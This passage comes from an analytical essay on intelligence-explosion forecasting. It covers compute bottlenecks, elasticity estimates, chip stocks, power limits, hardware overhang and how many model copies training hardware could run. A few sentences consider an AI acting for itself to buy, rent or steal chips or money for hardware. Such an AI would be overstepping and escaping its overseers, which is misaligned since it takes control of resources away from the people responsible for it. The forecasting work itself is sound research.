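Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these would not grow with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson responds that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This suggests that small experiments can be informative about large models,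 but predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting whether a new idea will still work at that size.

Finally, the CES formula with a negative ρ assumes that the scarcest input limits research progress. Davidson thinks, however, that AI research offers several routes to better systems, and one successful route may be enough. Some routes need little compute, such as improving the instructions developers give a model or building better tools around it.

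He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests that it would matter sooner, because with a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times the starting value at ρ = 0 but only 10 times at ρ = −0.2.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware.

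### What AI companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They show that with an elasticity above 1, an explosion depends on whether returns to research outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas. Below 1, an explosion happens only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

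Their method uses prices to estimate how easily compute can replace labour. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per researcher, and the easier it is to replace labour with compute, the larger the shift. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analyzed them in two ways that gave opposite answers.

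Using raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour replace each other easily and that the pace has no ceiling. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute for its large training runs, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments, so the CES formula caps the pace at its starting level.

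The results differ because the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper while its share of spending rose, as we would expect if companies were using it in place of labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, so they probably can't do without them.

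The data are too weak to choose between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the result, since the method depends on changes over time. But the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, when that number is supposed to be an input. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so some of the near-frontier version's very close fit to the data is automatic.

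The other figures are also rough, because the staff counts don't separate researchers from salespeople and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. I wouldn't revise a prior view of ρ much based on either estimate.

### Simulating the loop

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how large such an explosion would be. Their simulations begin when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The simulations assume that from then on the company gets no new chips and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

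They assume that the pace of software progress immediately rises by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The limits of what software can do on the available hardware are between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, and r falls steadily to zero as the software approaches them. At the start, r is between 0.4 and 3.6. Its median comes from a series of adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition:

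| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training phase | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed hardware reduce r from 4 to 1.7. Several steps are guesses, and a modest change to any of them could move the median below 1.

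The simulations give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about 20% for more than ten years. A "year of progress" is the amount that hardware and software together produce in a year at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that rate to software, so with fixed hardware, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten.

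The initial jump accounts for nearly all of this. Under the assumed distribution, the jump has a 60% chance of being at least sixfold and a 17% chance of being at least 20-fold. The full simulations give 57% and 18%. The feedback loop makes some runs faster and others slower, but the effects almost cancel out for these two results, so they would be much the same if software progress jumped once and then continued at a constant pace.

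It therefore matters how well Davidson and Houlden know the size of the jump, and the evidence is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated the effect on overall progress at 2 to 20 times, with an average equivalent to a tenfold gain in software progress. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, the total was nearly three times higher. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AIs may already have made the easiest improvements.

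Their model also uses an elasticity of 1, so it has no ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, the pace could rise at most 5.7-fold, just short of sixfold. At ρ = −0.2, a 20-fold pace would take about 100,000 times the starting labour. Someone who trusts the manufacturing estimates should therefore put the chance of three years' progress in one year well below 60%. Davidson's own estimate of 10 to 40% is for about five years' progress in one year, since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

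Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. In another version, AI assistance builds up over five years rather than arriving all at once. With more favourable values for r and more room for improvement, this raises the probability of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, but hardly changes the probability of three years' progress in one year.

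### The time it takes to train each model

A better training method produces a better AI only after someone trains a model with it, and the largest models take months to train. If every round of improvement needed a new model and training always took at least a month, there could be at most 12 rounds a year, however quickly the AIs found better methods.

Some improvements, such as better tools or brief extra training for an existing model, avoid this delay. Developers can also use part of each software gain to make training shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer has a two-month training run and achieves a 30-fold gain in efficiency. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model.

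One version of Forethought's simulations includes this trade-off. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run must halve, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five software doublings, it now doubles after every six. After 30 software doublings, progress would be 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of 64 times as fast.

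Retraining makes very little difference over a single year. The probability of at least three years' progress is 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the probability of at least ten years' progress is 19% and 17%. The rule also softens slowdowns, because training runs can get longer again as progress slows. If the results depend mostly on the initial jump, a change to the later acceleration can't affect them much. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for training time when estimating that jump, but that allowance is another judgement rather than a measurement.

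The rule assumes that developers can always shorten training when they need to. With no new chips, they could do this only by using fewer operations. Retraining would slow the loop much more if each useful new model needed a training run about as long as the last.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues look at the present, when people still do much of the research. They ask whether AI progress would continue to accelerate if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

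- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the growth in research effort from more capable AI
- the growth in AI capability from more efficient algorithms

They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents launched, which gives a product of about 0.6.

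The result is sensitive to the first quantity, which rises to 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples. Tenfold is the highest estimate of efficiency gains that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The threshold then falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate, the threshold would be about 42%. Their finding that the loop is too weak is a reasonable central estimate, but changing just one input could reverse it. They also think AI's effect on research has been growing.

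Even a loop that passed the threshold might do so only briefly, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose two steps each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only to 50.5%, so overall efficiency not quite doubles, and further work on that step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived gain a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making code run faster. But the room for improvement there can be small, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

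### More researchers or better ones

Most of these models treat many weak researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

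His model needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still have to do the rest, which limits the pace of research. In the model's main calibration, automating half of the tasks could never speed up research more than about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips are spread across them and the total amount of AI labour stays the same.

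Tadepalli calculates rates of return for efficiency and capability, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The return on efficiency is its yearly growth divided by the growth of research labour, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 on a logarithmic scale, which is barely above the threshold. He estimates the return on capability using research into the length of tasks AI can complete by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He calculates from the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives a return of 3.45.

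To allow for the uncertainty, he varied the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 49% of cases, both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so he thinks the main question is how quickly AI comes to need less computing to run at a given level of performance.

Estimates of that rate vary widely. One of the four he combines comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who traced algorithmic gains in language models from 2012 to 2023. Nearly all of the improvement they identified came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. Changes that didn't depend on scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period. If fixed hardware allowed only that kind of progress, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07, and the loop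 would die out almost at once. This is probably too pessimistic, because a developer with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that work at that scale. But the dependence on scale is a more serious threat to a software-only explosion than the 49% figure suggests.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute for experiments and training, counting only the compute to run AI researchers, so it cannot test the objection that experiments would hold up progress. It never reaches full automation, the point where Davidson and Houlden start. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient at a task, so it could miss an explosion driven by much better ideas. AI 2027, a scenario discussed below, relies heavily on such ideas.

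### What AI companies report

The companies' own figures show AI making a growing contribution, but they measure different things and outsiders can't easily check them. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from AI, and that the lines of code each engineer added to its products per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported smaller gains, of between 1.4 and 2 times.

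None of these measures how much faster AI itself is improving. More code is not necessarily more useful code, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Even if research labour had become four times as productive, the CES formula with equal weights and fixed compute would give a pace of only 1.6 times the starting value at ρ = −1 and 2 times at ρ = 0. These predictions differ clearly only when labour grows much more, so present gains are too small to show whether there is a low ceiling.

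The companies' tests of their own models show mixed results too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 types of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. But as Tadepalli notes, the company has published only the overall shares, so other researchers can't tell from the ratings which tasks are slowing the rest.

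Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a company would randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each of its research teams gets, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of people would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

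## How much AI hardware exists, and how fast can more be built?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI hardware equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Clippy's rental in Branwen's story would have taken all the hardware sold, including chips still waiting to be installed.

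That range depends on the assumed delay between a chip's sale and its installation. If the delay is one quarter, the stock running in December was what companies had sold by the end of September, or 16 million. If it is two quarters, the stock was 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by late 2025, which supports the higher figure. But NVIDIA may record a sale to a server maker before the final customer has the hardware, which would make the delay longer.

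### Counting chips from sales figures

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number for NVIDIA, the largest seller, by dividing its AI chip revenue by an estimated average price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales outside China at 4 million by October 2025, which fits the higher price better. For the next generation, Blackwell, the method gives 2.54 million chips, compared with Huang's figure of 3 million.

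Other companies' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates Google's from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and is least sure of its estimate for Amazon. For most individual chips and quarters, its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. The count leaves out gaming graphics cards and doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI thinks retirements make little difference, because most of the computing power ever sold is less than two years old.

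Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the second quarter of 2025, which implies about 31 million by the middle of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s, more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

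New capacity sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, used the nine-month doubling to project that the number of AI chips would grow from 20 million to 200 million by the end of 2028. But the doubling describes computing power, and the number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is faster. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. If the nine-month doubling continued, computing power would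 grow from the equivalent of 31 million H100s in mid-2026 to about 300 million by the end of 2028.

For running AI agents, the stock has grown faster than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's second index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens of earlier text. This depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents don't measure. On this index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the index, one chip in NVIDIA's GB300 system can serve eight times as many requests as an H200 (an H100 with more memory). In a test with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here, since moving from GB300 to Rubin should increase capacity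 about 2.2 times.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share from the company's statement that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16 billion in 2025 provides a check. If the company used an average of a million H100-equivalents during the year, it paid about $1.80 per chip-hour, within the range that Denain and Wu assume.

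In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers. The last column compares these figures with 16 million, the higher estimate of the running stock.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
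| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's statement in May that the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's compute. But if only 12 million were running, their share would be 51%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable, because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

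The rest of the world's chips run smaller developers' models, openly available models, image and video generators, recommendation systems and scientific software. A leading laboratory, or an AI acting for itself, would have to buy, rent or steal these chips to grow faster than the industry. If OpenAI had taken over every running AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, its computing power would have grown at most ninefold. At its recent rate of growth, it would achieve the same increase in about 19 months.

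More than 70% of AI compute is in the United States, according to Epoch AI estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models would need, came to nearly the same number. ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within a factor of ten, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring in or how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. China's own production is small, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026.

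### The largest training runs

As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 600 times the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter example model. At 30% of peak 16-bit speed, the run would take about 470 million chip-hours. All of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could have done this in 11 days, and the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide could have done it in about 29 hours.

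Much less information has been public since early 2025, because the leading companies no longer say how much compute they use for training. There seem to be no public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the three models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. If the largest training runs kept growing roughly fivefold a year, the largest one a year after Grok 4 would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would have taken 56 days on all the computing hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI also had to serve its users and run experiments, so such a run would have been hard to fit in without more chips. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether the trend continued or slowed.

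A training run of 10²⁶ operations is no longer exceptional. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that mark. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It assumes that the hardware for the largest run will cost $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI expects shortages of power and chips to slow the growth of this spending after that, from threefold to 20% a year.

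### Running out of other people's chips

A laboratory can grow faster than the chip industry by taking over hardware that others now use, but only until it has absorbed the rest. Epoch AI calls the remainder "headroom". OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew threefold in 2025. In Epoch AI's example, the two leading laboratories start with 20% of the world's compute and both rates continue. Their share then grows by a third each year:

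| Years from the start | World compute | Two leading laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 63% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 729 | 819.2 | 112% |

By the sixth year, the two laboratories would need more chips than exist. If the world's compute grew at the newer rate of 2.6-fold a year, they would reach that point in less than four years. At the same rate, all five developers in the earlier table would reach it in a little over two years if they quadrupled their compute each year, because they start with 38% of the world's total.

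In practice, growth would slow well before anyone reached 100%, because Google and Meta need chips for their own products and every other user would bid up the price. The example also treats the world's growth as independent of the laboratories' growth, although their orders are one reason chip companies expand production. Still, the example shows that chip production alone can't explain fourfold growth at the leading companies. Part of that growth comes from their rising share, which can't keep rising for long.

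Once that part is gone, fourfold annual growth requires the whole industry to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI says capital spending would then have to more than double each year. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, their historical rate, spending would have to grow 3.1-fold a year. In 2025, compute tripled while the largest cloud companies' spending grew by 70%. At that ratio, spending would have to grow 2.3-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the industry would spend between $5 trillion and $9.5 trillion in 2029, about 5 to 9% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

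The stock of AI hardware would keep growing even if spending on it stopped rising. Suppose the stock has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, then spending stays flat and chips keep improving by 30% a year. Ignoring retirements, the stock would grow by 80% in the first year, 58% in the second and 48% in the third. It would therefore take three years to grow about fourfold, whereas OpenAI's compute recently grew that much in one year.

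### Chips and memory

To make an AI chip, manufacturers need arithmetic circuits and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, and they have to join the two closely together in a step called advanced packaging. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and memory, rather than the circuits, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

Some of the past growth came from existing chip-making capacity. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and a chip factory can switch to a new design fairly easily. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) predicts that such advantages will eventually run out. Further growth would then depend on new factories, which take years to build. This includes growth in memory, which also comes from specialised chip factories. Packaging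 lines can probably be added faster, but they don't help without memory to package.

The increase in Google's chip shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 shows that supply to one customer can rise very quickly. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Google may have secured packaging and memory that would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

### Electricity and buildings

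OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the power needed. At the end of 2025, it had about 1.1 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide would need about 17 gigawatts. OpenAI's power per H100-equivalent fell by about 30% in 2025 as it moved to newer chips. If the whole world matched that drop while growing its compute 2.6-fold, it would need another 14 gigawatts within a year, as much as about 11 million American homes use.

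Large sites have so far kept up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. xAI expanded its existing Colossus 1 site in Tennessee from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025. A new site also needs land, permits and a grid connection, which can take years where the grid is already crowded.

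Developers want their next sites to be much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, on current trends, the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, nearly five times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts across all its sites in 2027.

Local opposition could slow construction further. Understanding AI notes that many candidates campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 American elections, and that the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, are expected to make AI regulation a priority.

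### Money and rental prices

Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had assumed growth of about 70%. Spending is now growing almost as fast as the 2.3-fold rate needed for fourfold growth in compute under the more favourable assumption. Growth in the world's compute has not sped up to match so far. Some of the money goes on land and buildings that will hold chips later, and some may just cover higher component prices.

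It is doubtful that the companies can keep this up. Analysts expect the five to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but all except Microsoft already have capital spending that exceeds the cash they earn from operations. Those four have to raise the difference from lenders or investors, who could stop funding them in much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

Rental prices suggest that supply is currently the tighter constraint. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though older chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. An AI company that wanted many more chips within weeks would have to outbid the customers already using them.

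### When AI designs and builds the chips

All of these limits assume people do most of the work of designing and making chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over this work too. Besides the software loop, it describes a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them. Either would give the AI more compute, which it could use to improve chips or production further.

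| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a new model | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | about 65% | 10⁶-fold |
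| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build factories | about 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate once they are running. In the past, each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar could buy. That gives a value of about 5 for r, the measure used for software, well above the threshold of 1. Forethought expects a lower value in future because AI would multiply the thinking but not the laboratory equipment, and because chips are getting closer to physical limits. The current type of chip may have only about a hundredfold improvement left. The full millionfold improvement would require technology close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information.

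In chip production, doubling the number of robots and factories doubles how many more they can build, so r is about 1 even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. All the probabilities are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and war.

Chip research is harder to automate than AI research, even though much of it also happens on computers. AI companies can record their researchers' work and train models on it, but much of the knowledge in chip manufacturing belongs to specialists at other companies, who teach it to apprentices in person. Chip research tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires making something physical. Producing chips also requires robotics, where AI has progressed more slowly.

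Better chip designs also take effect more slowly than better software, because they improve only the chips made from then on, while a more efficient algorithm can run on every suitable chip as soon as it is ready. If factories switched to making chips that were twice as fast, at a time when the world's total computing power would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, the total would be only about 21% higher after three months than with the old design, and about 62% higher after a year. The faster the industry is already growing, the sooner new chips provide most of the computing power.

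Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first, followed by chip technology and then production. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, the other loops could still cause one later. In Forethought's gradual scenario, the time it takes to build things initially limits progress to about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Progress eventually becomes extremely fast because there is so much room to grow.

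The order also affects who would be in control. A software explosion could happen inside one American company, using chips it already has. An explosion that needed better chips would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed far more factories would favour countries with a large industrial base, such as China. The longer an AI has to wait for new hardware, the more people outside its developer have a chance to slow it down.

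## Would a large stock of chips make the takeoff faster?

A self-improving AI that needs new chips has to wait for factories to make them. If enough suitable chips already exist when someone finishes the software, the AI can skip the wait. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, and many expect it to make the takeoff faster. They disagree about the effect of making more chips today, which could leave more hardware for a new AI to spread over, or could bring powerful AI sooner, while each copy is still expensive to run.

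### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg addressed this question in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They started from the familiar prediction that computers as powerful as a brain will become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI will follow within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion will come by 2070. Critics usually attack the middle step, since people with fast hardware may still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg partly agreed, noting that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much.

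They reasoned that if hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will use about as much computing as its developers can afford. The developers will have little left for extra copies, so the explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving until the software is ready.

Suppose a fixed budget buys twice as much computing every two years. If the software arrives just as the budget can pay for one copy, it will be another two years before the budget can pay for two. If the software arrives 20 years later, the same budget pays for 1,024 copies on the first day. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would be gradual and a late one sudden, and that a late, smooth one is hard to argue for.

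The argument assumes that developers leave the extra hardware unused while they wait. That was a reasonable picture of AI in 2010, but developers have since improved their models largely by spending more on computing, so the situation is now closer to one where hardware limits progress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the same year, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" that would let AIs copy themselves until they outnumbered people, perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. The book's model is a fraction:

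rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low for hardware because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book.

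One reader in the group objected that if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already be using a lot of it before their AI reaches human level. Another replied that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware, but thought this would matter for a small project and not for one with a government's budget. The objection is good, and it applies more strongly to today's AI companies than to the projects people imagined in 2014.

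### What counts as an overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed. As soon as one such system exists, many probably will. Without an overhang, the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

Other writers use "compute overhang" differently. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when its author asked some friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post recommends defining the term or avoiding it, and suggests one possible definition: the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition concerns training a bigger model, while the AI Impacts definition concerns running more copies of a finished one.

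The extra computing can also come from different places:

| Source of extra computing | What the developer does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it already controls | Moves them from training or customers to running copies | The other work stops |
| Chips other people control | Buys or rents them | Price, contracts and the number that exist |
| More efficient software | Gets more work from the same chips | How much waste is left to remove |

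LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses the term for the last row, where new algorithms exploit existing computers far better than the old ones did. In chess, for example, one estimate is that a recent version of the program Stockfish, running on a 1994 home-computer processor, could match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The gains multiply, so a developer that doubled the chips on a task by reassigning its own, tripled that number by renting more, and made its software three times as efficient would have 18 times as much effective compute. Limits on chip sales would affect only renting and buying.

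### From one training run to 290,000 copies

The chips that trained a model are the most obvious source, because the developer has them on the day the model is finished. Since training takes about 6 × N × D operations and generating a token about 2 × N, the operations in one training run could generate 3 × D tokens, or three times as many as the model trained on. If the run lasted T seconds and each copy generates s tokens a second, then:

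number of copies = 3 × D / (T × s)

Chips that train a model on 15 trillion tokens over 90 days could use it to generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days. That is about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 290,000 copies at 20 tokens a second each. The model's size doesn't change this estimate, because a larger model needs proportionally more hardware to train.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, arrived at a much higher number for Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 40 per copy, such a cluster could run 1.2 million copies.

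The two results are consistent. At 30% of peak speed, 24,000 H100s would need only about ten days to train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. Putting ten days and 40 tokens a second into the formula gives 1.3 million copies. A developer that trains its model faster must have more chips, so it can run more copies afterwards.

Real numbers will differ for several reasons. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training because they spend more time waiting for memory. If they reach 30% of peak speed in training but only 10% in generation, the estimate falls from 290,000 copies to about 96,000. Long reasoning also takes more computation per token, because of attention. If this doubles the computation, the estimate falls to about 48,000.

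Reinforcement learning raises the number of chips needed again. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. These attempts take a lot of computing that the formula leaves out, because D counts only the text in the main training phase. If reinforcement learning needs as many chip-hours as everything else, a developer that still wants to finish in 90 days needs twice the chips, which brings the total back to about 96,000. These adjustments are only illustrative, but they show that the simple formula can easily be wrong by a factor of several in either direction.

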